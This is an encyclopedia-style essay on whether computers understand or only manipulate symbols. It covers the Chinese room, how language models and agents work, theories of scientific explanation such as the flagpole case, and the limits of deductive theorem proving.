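# Machine understanding, deductive algorithms and the Chinese room argument

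## Algorithms, deduction and symbols

Machine understanding is a topic in the philosophy of mind and of computing that concerns whether a computer can understand and explain a problem or only manipulate symbols according to rules. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid down the theory of computing machines in 1936, expected computers to become intelligent. In 1950 he proposed a test that would count a machine as intelligent if it could pass for a human in typed conversation. By the late 1970s some AI researchers were saying that their programs already understood simple English stories. In response, the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued in 1980 that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated his argument ever since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts.

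For most of that time the machines under discussion were imaginary, because no real program answered hard questions as well as an expert. Some now do. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected fifty unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics and gave them to AI agents, which here are language models with software that lets them search the web and run code. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of under three dollars a problem.

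One of the fifty tasks is to find the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing. The expected route is to find an earlier paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, write a script that solves them numerically without failing at the points where they diverge, and read the answer off the solution. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day. The grade depends only on the final number.

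If a program returns the right number, what more would it take to say that it understands the problem? An examiner might ask why the answer comes out as it does, or how it would change if an angle in the set-up were different. The head of a research group might care more about whether the program could have come up with the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory, asked the right questions about it and turned those questions into calculations. In *Is Physics Dead?*, the physicist Sous (2026) likewise thinks that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculations matter.

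Spotting mistakes might count as well. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. When the researchers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in the human work, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. A philosopher might instead ask that the program's symbols be about black holes, as a physicist's thoughts are. A program could meet some of these demands and fail others, so we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

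### Algorithms and programs

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result, such as long multiplication, that is exact enough to be carried out without using judgement. Logicians use the term "effective method", for which *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

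A standard example from logic is the test for whether a sentence is true whatever the facts are. Someone who doesn't know whether it is raining can test "either it is raining or it is not raining" by listing the two possibilities and using a fixed table to check that the whole sentence is true in both.

A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can execute, and a running program is the physical process of a machine executing it. Turing's 1936 design for a universal machine separates the two. A memory holds the instructions along with the data, and the instructions do nothing until a control mechanism reads them and carries them out. Almost every modern computer is built this way. Turing also held that such a machine can carry out every effective method, a claim that logicians call the Church–Turing thesis. This is why people arguing about what programs can do rarely specify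 the make of the computer. When philosophers ask whether a program could understand, they mean a running one. "Strong AI", Searle's name for the view he attacked, is the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind that understands.

### Syntax and semantics

The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human computers, who did not need to know what their calculations were for. He also wrote a chess program of the same sort, a "paper machine" for a person to work through by hand. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow the instructions and write "N-KB3" on a slip of paper, and a player in the next room would take it for a sensible opening move.

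The person following the instructions works only with syntax, which is the form of the symbols and the rules for combining and rewriting them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) calls such symbols "formal", meaning only that a person can identify them by their shapes. Semantics covers what the symbols mean or refer to and whether statements made with them are true. The person can follow all the instructions without knowing that "N-KB3" refers to a knight or to the third square on the king's bishop's file.

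Well-designed rules can keep syntax consistent with semantics. For example, one rule lets anyone who has a line of the form "if P then Q" and the line "P" write down "Q". Applying this rule requires only the ability to match shapes, not an understanding of what P and Q are about. Yet it never leads from true lines to a false one, and rules with this property make mechanical logic possible.

### Deduction and induction

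Deduction is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, so copper conducts electricity. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general rule, and true premises do not guarantee its conclusion. For example, every copper wire tested so far has conducted electricity, so the next one will. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes induction as drawing the "best" conclusions from a set of observations. Philosophers have disagreed since David Hume, in the eighteenth century, about what could justify such a step.

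Deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. For example, the argument "All metals are liquid at room temperature; copper is a metal; therefore, copper is liquid at room temperature" is valid, but its conclusion is false because the first premise is false. The initial premises have to come from a source other than deduction.

### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text in pieces called tokens. One widely used method keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which this method splits into "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop.

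The model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, one token at a time. The probability of a whole sequence is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". So the task reduces to a single question, repeated: given the tokens so far, how likely is each possible next one? The crudest way to answer is to count. If "the" occurs a thousand times in a body of text and "cat" comes next in twenty of those places, the estimate for "cat" after "the" is 2%. Early models worked like this, looking back a word or two. They gave a probability of zero to any combination that happened to be missing from the text, unless someone adjusted the counts.

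Modern models replace the table of counts with a neural network. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The token that does come next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text. A loss function measures the error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. This process repeats across a vast amount of text. Engineers also test the network on examples from outside the training set, because a network can reach a low training loss by fitting accidental features of its training examples along with their general patterns.

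Further training often uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an attempt, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem, a reward function scores it, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this is appealing because it is typically easier to recognize a good output than to write one from scratch. Today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, depend on reinforcement learning.

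A language model produces text in a loop. It computes probabilities for the next token, the surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. An agent like the one in the physics test adds an outer loop, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. When the model writes a command to search the web or run a script, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text.

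### Executing a rule and deducing a conclusion

All of this is rule-following, which might seem to make all of it deduction. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued for something close to that in 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account, in which a computation is a specialised mathematical deduction whose premises are the instructions. For example, a two-line program might store the value 2 in a location called r, then add 3 to the value in r. From the statement that a machine has executed both lines in order, it follows logically that r now contains 5.

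That is correct, but the conclusion is about a storage location. Suppose the programmer uses r to stand for the number of people in a lift, because two got in and then three more. Whether there are five people in the lift depends on whether the programmer counted properly and whether anyone has got out, and neither can be deduced from the instructions. The point also applies beyond computers. The encyclopedia adds that the successful execution of any string of instructions can take the form of a deduction, even when no computer could carry them out.

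The gap is clearer in a cruder program whose only rule is to print "rain tomorrow" if it rained today and "dry tomorrow" otherwise. If it rained today, it follows with certainty that the program will print "rain tomorrow", but not that it will rain tomorrow. The program executes its rule perfectly without deducing anything about the weather.

Every program executes rules, but only some programs deduce conclusions about their subject matter. A theorem prover starts from axioms and applies rules of inference, such as the rule that derives Q from P and "if P then Q". Each line it prints therefore follows from the axioms and not merely from the program. Turing showed in 1936 that the universal machine can prove every formula that is provable in David Hilbert's first-order logic. A deductive algorithm is a procedure that derives conclusions from given premises by fixed rules of logic.

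A language model executes its arithmetic as strictly as the two-line program does. The parameters, the prompt and the random numbers together determine the next token, and a person with paper and pencil could derive the same token, given far more than a lifetime. This derivation proves only that the machine prints the token, not that the sentence it completes is true. To produce a true sentence, the model relies on parameters that training fitted to examples, and going from examples to a new case is induction. The physics results show some of this induction. Astra still scored 92% without web access, and since many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature, Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have effectively memorised large parts of it. As far as they know, nobody had published the answers, so the agent had to apply familiar formulas to unfamiliar cases.

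A language model can still write out a valid deduction. Chandra and colleagues mention open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and a solution to such a problem is a proof. An agent can also write and run a fully deductive script. Anyone can check the deduction line by line in the text or script, but examples and rewards have shaped the process that chose those lines.

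### Two doubts about machine understanding

People who deny that computers understand may have either of two quite different things in mind.

One doubt about deduction is that deriving conclusions from premises, however well a machine does it, cannot produce an explanation. This doubt draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at the solution to a problem and then criticise the guess. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) reports that Popper summed up this process as "conjecture and refutation". The physicist David Deutsch applied this thinking to AI and, according to *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024), concluded that general machine intelligence requires a philosophical breakthrough on how people form and criticise explanations.

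The other doubt is Searle's, that no program is enough for meaning. Roger Schank's programs at Yale answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, and their admirers said the programs literally understood the stories. Searle objected by imagining himself in a room, working by hand through such a program for stories in Chinese, a language he did not know.

Someone can hold one of these doubts without the other. Deutsch thinks that general machine intelligence is achievable. Searle's doubt applies equally to theorem provers, language models and a program that made bold guesses and criticised them as Popper recommended, so it has no special connection with deduction. The doubt about deduction is hard to apply to a language model, since most of what the model has to go on came from examples.

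## What it means to understand and explain a problem

These two doubts involve different meanings of "understand". Searle doubts whether a machine can understand sentences, while the doubt that draws on Popper is about whether it can understand why something is so.

A person can easily understand a sentence without understanding why it is true, or understand something about why a thing happens without being able to follow a sentence about it. Anyone who speaks English understands the sentence "The flagpole's shadow is ten metres long". They know what flagpoles, shadows and metres are, and they could check the length with a tape measure, but they may have no idea why the shadow is that long. A toddler who has discovered that pulling a plug makes the lamp go out understands a little about why the room went dark, though she couldn't follow a sentence about electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia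 of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that some philosophers think people may first grasp how things depend on one another by handling them, and only later form a mental picture of those dependencies.

Philosophers use the term "explanatory understanding" for grasping why something is so. It seems to require more than a true answer to a why-question. Suppose a reliable friend tells someone that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The listener now knows the cause, but Duncan Pritchard expects them to keep asking questions until they see how the cause produces the effect. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger also separates explanatory understanding from the understanding of a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics, and argues that neither reduces to the other.

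Someone can know the solution to a problem, and even why it is right, without understanding the problem. Students learn that the planets travel around the Sun in ellipses, and many can use this to calculate where a planet will be, but far fewer could say what had puzzled astronomers before anyone thought of ellipses.

### Whether grasping is a feeling or an ability

Someone who understands an explanation, rather than merely possessing it, is usually said to "grasp" it. This metaphor can be interpreted as describing a feeling that something suddenly makes sense. Carl Hempel, the philosopher who did most to shape the modern theory of explanation, was wary of understanding for this reason. A bad explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, can remove someone's puzzlement as well as a good one.

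Research in psychology supports this worry. Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. The philosopher Henk de Regt concluded that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. This helps anyone who wants to test whether a machine understands, because testing for a feeling would require first settling whether the machine is conscious.

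The main alternative is that grasping is an ability. Catherine Elgin, de Regt and others hold that people who grasp how things connect can do things others can't. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate what will happen if she changes a part. Stephen Grimm compares this to having a map in which arrows join quantities that depend on one another. Someone who has taken in the map can change one quantity in their head and follow the arrows to see what else changes. Alison Hills describes the ability as a kind of control over reasons. Someone without it might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related, and so be unable to infer anything further from them.

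Other philosophers doubt that these abilities are unique to understanding. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, someone knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". But this dispute is mostly about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Both sides expect someone who understands an engine to be able to answer questions about it, so these abilities are good evidence of understanding on either view.

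*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) describes a physics student who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity alone doesn't explain this, because it pulls the block straight down. The slope also pushes back on the block, at right angles to the slope's surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. A novice finds it odd that a slope should push anything. He can still learn by rote where to draw the arrow for this exercise and get full marks, but then put arrows in the wrong places when the set-up changes.

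Strevens thinks that the student believes the correct explanation, and even knows it, but doesn't grasp it. Sullivan or Khalifa could reply that the student simply lacks some further knowledge, such as when surfaces push back. But more facts may not help. Another of Strevens's students memorises the definition of a technical term in biology and still has no idea how to use it in an exercise. Strevens thinks that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it.

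### Explanation as deduction

All of this assumes that there is a correct explanation to grasp. Hempel had a precise account of what one is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* takes as the real beginning of the modern discussion. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with the particular conditions at the time:

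C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (a description of the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then shoots up. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. So the glass warms first and expands, making more room inside, and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did, and the column rises. Physicists can explain a law in the same way, as when they derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the Earth.

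Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must contain general laws that the derivation needs, they must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation, and they must be true.

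On this account, prediction and explanation have the same logical form and differ only in timing. We explain an event if we find the premises after it has happened, and predict it if we derive it from the premises beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that many everyday explanations fall short of this standard. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

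If the model is right, the doubt about deduction is unfounded, because a theorem prover supplied with true laws and conditions would explain every event it derived.

### The flagpole

A simple case shows that the model is wrong. It goes back to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, according to *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One*. A 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground, and the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole, its shadow and the ray that just clears the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, so that

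tan A = H / S

where A is the angle of the Sun, H the height of the pole and S the length of the shadow. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 metres long. This derivation meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, and it does explain the length of the shadow.

The same equation works backwards. If the shadow is 10 metres long and the Sun is at 45 degrees, the pole must be 10 metres tall. The law is the same, the premises are just as true and easy to test, and the conclusion is just as certain. But the pole is 10 metres tall because somebody made it that tall, not because of its shadow. We can also derive the Sun's angle from the pole and the shadow, though neither causes it.

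So a valid derivation from true laws is not enough for an explanation. The backward derivation is still useful, because a surveyor might use it to find the height of a pole that she can't climb. It gives her an excellent reason to believe that the pole is 10 metres tall, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Being able to predict something isn't enough to explain it either, since the surveyor can predict what a tape measure will show without explaining it. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about galaxies. Astronomers know the basic forces very well and can run simulations that closely match telescope observations, but understanding how galaxies evolve also means grasping how the larger patterns emerge and which features matter.

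Hempel himself suggested that the direction of explanation might reflect people's practical interests more than any feature of the world. van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, gives a story that seems to support this view. A man builds a tower on the spot where he killed a maid he had loved, making it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the tower's height.

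However, the shadow the man wanted explains the tower's height, and he had that shadow in mind before he built anything. If he had wanted a shorter shadow, he would have built a lower tower. If someone hangs an awning over the terrace today and spoils the shadow, the tower stays the same height.

### Interventions and what-if questions

That reply relies on a general method for finding the direction of an explanation, which is to ask what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone. *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022) calls such a change an intervention. In Woodward's simple version of the theory, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention may affect Y only through X.

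Sawing a piece off the flagpole shortens its shadow, and replacing the Sun with a lamp at a different angle also changes the shadow. But blocking the light before it reaches the pole removes the shadow without changing the pole's height. The height and the angle of the light therefore cause the shadow, not the other way around.

Woodward keeps the deduction and adds a requirement to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it. Physicists derive the strength of the field from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the density of the charge:

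E = λ / 2πε₀r

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. This counts as an explanation because the same law and the same method also give the field when the charge is denser, or when someone bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a sheet. An explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions of this kind.

The requirement also rules out irrelevant premises. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The generalisation that men who take the pills don't get pregnant is true, and it implies that he won't. But the pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

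Answers to what-if questions hold over a limited range. By Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, which holds until the spring is stretched far enough to break. Newton's law of gravity holds over a much wider range but fails where general relativity becomes important. Someone who understands a spring should know roughly where the answers stop being correct, so understanding comes in degrees.

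The main objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular. To intervene on the pole is to cause a change in it, so anyone who doesn't already know what causes are will learn little from a definition in terms of interventions. Woodward concedes that this is not fully satisfying and looks for ordinary facts that correlate with the direction of causation. For example, across many poles and times of day, the height of the pole and the Sun's angle vary independently, while the length of the shadow varies with both.

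In *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, Elliott and Lange (2022) answer that the direction can't consist in this pattern. They imagine that someone blows up flagpoles over a day and, by coincidence, the heights of the poles we observe rise and fall with the Sun's angle. The heights and the angle are then correlated, yet each pole still causes its shadow. The example is convincing as an objection to an account of what causation is, but it doesn't make the what-if test any less useful.

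Mathematics poses a different difficulty because nobody can intervene on a number, and the interventionist account described in the encyclopedia is meant to cover only causal explanations. A mathematician can still drop one of a theorem's assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is close enough to a what-if question for an examiner's purposes.

### Popper's problem situations

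A person could answer what-if questions about a theory and still not know what the theory was for. Popper thought this was the more serious gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he set out to account for the growth of knowledge without induction, starting from problems rather than observations. According to the *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE*, he told students in the introductory philosophy of science course he taught for many years that nobody can understand a theory apart from the problem it was meant to solve. They had to reconstruct its problem situation, which is the problem together with the background knowledge and earlier attempts that made it a problem.

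Popper used the planets as an example in the lectures. Early astronomers saw that nearly all the stars keep their places relative to one another, while a few wander. This is a puzzle only for someone who expects the heavens to move in an orderly way. Astronomers tried to explain the wandering by putting the planets on crystal spheres around the Earth, then with Ptolemy's more complicated system of circles. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre, and Kepler eventually found equations for the planets' elliptical orbits. Each attempt left something for later astronomers to explain. A student who knows this history can say what problem the ellipses were meant to solve and why a clever person might have resisted them.

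Popper said that we come to understand a problem by trying to solve it and failing. For example, someone who models Mars as moving around the Earth in a single circle at constant speed will find that the real planet sometimes appears to stop and go backwards. They learn from this failure that any solution must account for the backward motion. Popper warned that students who learn mathematics and science without the history of such attempts get no real understanding.

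That is surely too strong. Some people solve a problem at the first attempt, and it would be strange to say they understood it less well than those who failed. A more serious objection is that knowing why people proposed a theory is different from knowing why the world is as it is. A historian could reconstruct Ptolemy's problem situation and understand exactly why he added each circle, even though the planets don't move as he supposed. To explain how the planets move, Popper relied on deduction from universal laws and initial conditions. This is essentially Hempel's model, so the flagpole is a counterexample to Popper's view as well. His account works much better for understanding problems than for understanding why things happen.

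### Deutsch's hard-to-vary criterion

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, summarises a proposal by Deutsch, who builds on Popper, that good explanations are hard to vary. Deutsch's example of an explanation that is easy to vary is a Greek myth about the seasons, in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is periodically sad. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or sadness with anger, and the myth would still account for winter. If the seasons had turned out differently, the storyteller could adjust the god's moods to fit.

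The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted and keeps pointing in nearly the same direction as the Earth goes around the Sun. For part of the year the northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes it more directly and the days are longer. Half a year later the same happens in the southern half. Very little in this explanation could be changed. The angle of the tilt has to be measured, but the rest then follows from geometry, including that it is summer in Australia when it is winter in Greece. Without the tilt there would be no such seasons. The explanation also has to fit everything else astronomers know about the Earth's motion.

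Being hard to vary is different from being simple. Elton quotes Deutsch's remark that plenty of simple explanations are easy to vary, "such as 'Demeter did it'".

It is difficult to say how hard an explanation is to vary. Elton notes that nobody had formalized the principle, and that it makes sense only relative to a limited set of permitted changes. Without that limit, enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so all explanations are equally easy to vary. For a statistical model, the permitted changes might be those that keep the same design and number of adjustable parameters. For the myth and the tilted axis there is no obvious set, and we have to rely on our sense of which changes are fair.

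The flagpole raises another difficulty for Deutsch's criterion. The geometry is just as hard to vary when we use the shadow's length to explain the pole's height as when we use the pole's height to explain the shadow's length. To reject the explanation from shadow to pole, Deutsch has to rely on what we already know about what causes a pole's height. His criterion works well for exposing explanations that would fit anything, but it can't determine the direction of explanation without this causal knowledge.

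### Five abilities

These accounts disagree about what understanding is, but together they suggest what to ask of a person or a machine that has just produced an answer. Can it:

1. derive the answer;
2. say why the answer holds, and not only that it follows;
3. answer what-if questions, including about what would stay the same;
4. transfer the explanation to a new case;
5. say why the problem was a problem?

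Suppose a student has learned by heart the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The proof assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a as 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

The student writes out the proof without a mistake, which is the first ability. When the examiner asks why the result holds, he repeats a line of the proof. The examiner then asks what would happen with 4 in place of 2. The square root of 4 is 2, so the proof has to break down somewhere, but the student can't say where. (It breaks down because a² can be a multiple of 4 when a is not, as with a = 2.) He also can't adapt the proof to the square root of 3, where "a multiple of 3" takes the place of "even". He doesn't know why anyone cared about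 the proof, which refuted the assumption some people held that a small enough unit would fit a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. He could memorise all these answers too, so the examiner has to keep coming up with new questions.

An oracle that is always right has different strengths and weaknesses. Suppose first that it gives only numbers. It shows no working, so nobody can tell whether it derives anything, but it would get full marks on a test that grades only final answers. It is very good at what-if questions and new cases. Asked for the length of the shadow after someone saws a metre off the flagpole, it answers 9 metres. Asked for the height of the original pole after someone screens off the light, it still answers 10 metres. It can't say why, or what made the question worth asking. But a person who asked it enough of these questions could work out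 that the shadow depends on the pole and not the other way round, and would then understand something the oracle had never stated.

If the oracle could answer in sentences, and was right about reasons and history as well as numbers, it would pass all five, though Searle would still ask whether it understood the sentences.

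## What a deductive algorithm can and cannot do

Of the five abilities, deriving an answer is the one computers have had longest. Some derivations are short enough to follow on paper.

### A proof by matching symbols

Suppose a lamp glows whenever its switch is on and its fuse works. The switch is on, but the lamp doesn't glow, so the fuse doesn't work. A computer with no other information about lamps can derive this by resolution, a method that the logician John Alan Robinson published in 1965.

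Someone first has to put the premises into a standard form. Let S stand for "the switch is on", F for "the fuse works" and L for "the lamp glows". The premise "if S and F, then L" becomes "not-S or not-F or L". The two are equivalent because each is false only when S and F are true and L is false.

Resolution then needs only one rule. Find a line that contains a letter and another line that contains the same letter with "not" in front of it. Delete the letter from both lines and join whatever is left with "or". To prove a conclusion, the program adds its opposite to the premises and tries to reach a contradiction. The conclusion here is not-F, so the program adds F:

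1. not-S or not-F or L (premise)
2. S (premise)
3. not-L (premise)
4. F (the opposite of the conclusion)
5. not-F or L (from lines 1 and 2, deleting S)
6. not-F (from lines 5 and 3, deleting L)
7. an empty line (from lines 6 and 4, deleting F)

The empty line marks a contradiction, since F and not-F can't both be true. So if the premises are true, F is false. Line 6 is already the conclusion, but in many proofs the conclusion never appears on its own line, so the program always looks for the empty line.

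The same method handles statements that use "all" and "some", which belong to first-order logic. "Every metal conducts electricity" becomes "not-Metal(x) or Conducts(x)", where x can be anything. Given the line "Metal(copper)", the program replaces x with "copper" so that "Metal(x)" has the same shape as "Metal(copper)", deletes the matching pair and writes "Conducts(copper)".

### Soundness and completeness

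Resolution, like the rule that derives Q from P and "if P then Q", never derives a false line from true ones. It derives "A or B" from "A or P" and "B or not-P". Suppose both of those lines are true. If P is true, then B must be true, and if P is false, then A must be true, so "A or B" is true either way. Logicians call a set of rules with this property "sound".

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that never derived anything would also be sound. It is harder to find rules that can also derive everything that follows from the premises. An interpretation of some symbols is a choice of what they stand for, and a sentence follows from some premises if it is true in every interpretation in which they are all true. In his doctoral thesis of 1929, the logician Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that whenever a sentence follows from some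 premises, the rules can derive it in a finite number of steps. (His more famous incompleteness theorem is a different result, about the axioms of arithmetic.) Resolution is complete in a similar way, because if the conclusion follows, some finite series of steps leads to the empty line.

Syntax and semantics match remarkably well here. A program that only compares the shapes of symbols can find every consequence that holds in all interpretations, even though there are infinitely many interpretations to check.

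But the match doesn't determine what the symbols mean to the machine. S could instead stand for "Ann is in the office", F for "Bob is in the office" and L for "the office is noisy". The seven lines would then prove that Bob isn't in, and the computer would go through exactly the same steps. The proof works for every interpretation, so nothing in it can determine that the symbols refer to lamps. Adding premises doesn't always settle what the symbols refer to. In the 1930s Thoralf Skolem showed that all the true first-order sentences about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are also true of a larger system, with extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones.

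The same is true of a person who works through the seven lines on paper, except that the person can also look at the lamp. So the completeness theorem doesn't settle Searle's doubt.

### Premises and search

Like the argument about liquid copper, the lamp proof fails if a premise is false. If the bulb has burnt out, for example, the lamp won't glow even if the fuse works. Resolution can't detect the false premise. At most, it could derive a contradiction if someone added the premise that the fuse works, and even then it wouldn't show which premise to give up.

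A deductive program can help people notice that they have left out a premise. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes an example. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and suggested that he write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. To write the last step in Lean, Fukui had to state separately a claim that he had passed over in his manuscript, and he saw that he had never proved it. Lean didn't supply the missing proof, and his argument still depends on that claim.

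Even with the right premises, a program has to find the proof. If there are ten possible moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty moves, and a machine that tried a billion sequences every second would need about three thousand years to try them all. For statements without "all" or "some", a program can instead check every combination of true and false for the letters that stand for simple sentences. Three letters have eight combinations, but a hundred letters have more than 10³⁰.

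Early researchers hoped to avoid this with heuristics, rules of thumb about which moves look promising. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, used them to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Hao Wang then wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in under five minutes. Systematic methods worked for theorems of that size, but they become impractical for some larger problems. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes without two of them sharing, which even a child can see.

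A faster computer would help with long searches, but some searches never end. Suppose a program has the premises that Ann is a person and that every person's mother is a person, and someone asks it whether Ann is a doctor. It can derive that Ann's mother is a person, then that her mother's mother is, and so on for ever. It never reaches "Ann is a doctor", because that doesn't follow. A programmer could add a check for this particular loop, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it follows from given premises. Turing's proof translates the workings of any computing machine into premises, so that a certain sentence follows exactly when the machine eventually prints a certain symbol. An algorithm that could always decide what follows could therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints that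 symbol, which Turing had shown no algorithm can do.

First-order logic is complete but undecidable. If a sentence follows from the premises, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may run for ever, and no algorithm can always determine whether a search still running will succeed.

### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Most of what a program could deduce isn't worth deducing. "The switch is on" implies "the switch is on or the Moon is made of cheese", along with infinitely many similar statements. The rules of logic permit all of these deductions and don't rank them. Someone also has to decide which facts to include as premises, and the lamp example shows how easy it is to leave out a relevant one. Adding a premise about the bulb isn't enough, because the wiring might be faulty or the power might be out.

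Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, thought that this problem would defeat artificial intelligence. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Dreyfus reported that Simon and his colleagues' own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, in 35 moves. He argued that people find a good move or understand a sentence through a vague sense of the whole situation, which draws their attention to the part that matters, rather than by searching through possibilities.

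Dreyfus gives a fuller version of the argument in his later book, *What Computers Can't Do*. In his example, someone who sees a hazy layer on an apple will take it for dust if they think the apple is wax, and for moisture if they think it is fresh. The meaning of the detail depends on the whole, most of which stays in the background, unstated. A computer, by contrast, has to take up each piece of information "explicitly or not at all". A programmer could write rules for deciding which facts are relevant in each situation, but the program would then need further rules for recognising the situation, and so on without end.

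The simplest reply is that a computer needn't solve a problem the way people do. The program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself at chess in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions. This is a good reply about chess, where the board and the record of the game contain every relevant fact, but it doesn't help much with the lamp example.

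Another reply came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who developed a logic in which a program may assume that things are normal unless it has information otherwise. It can conclude that the lamp will glow, then withdraw the conclusion when it learns that the bulb has burnt out. This is closer to how people reason, but it gives up deduction's guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion. Somebody also has to specify what counts as normal. Starting in 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense by hand, as millions of facts and rules, but it never came close to the general competence he had hoped for.

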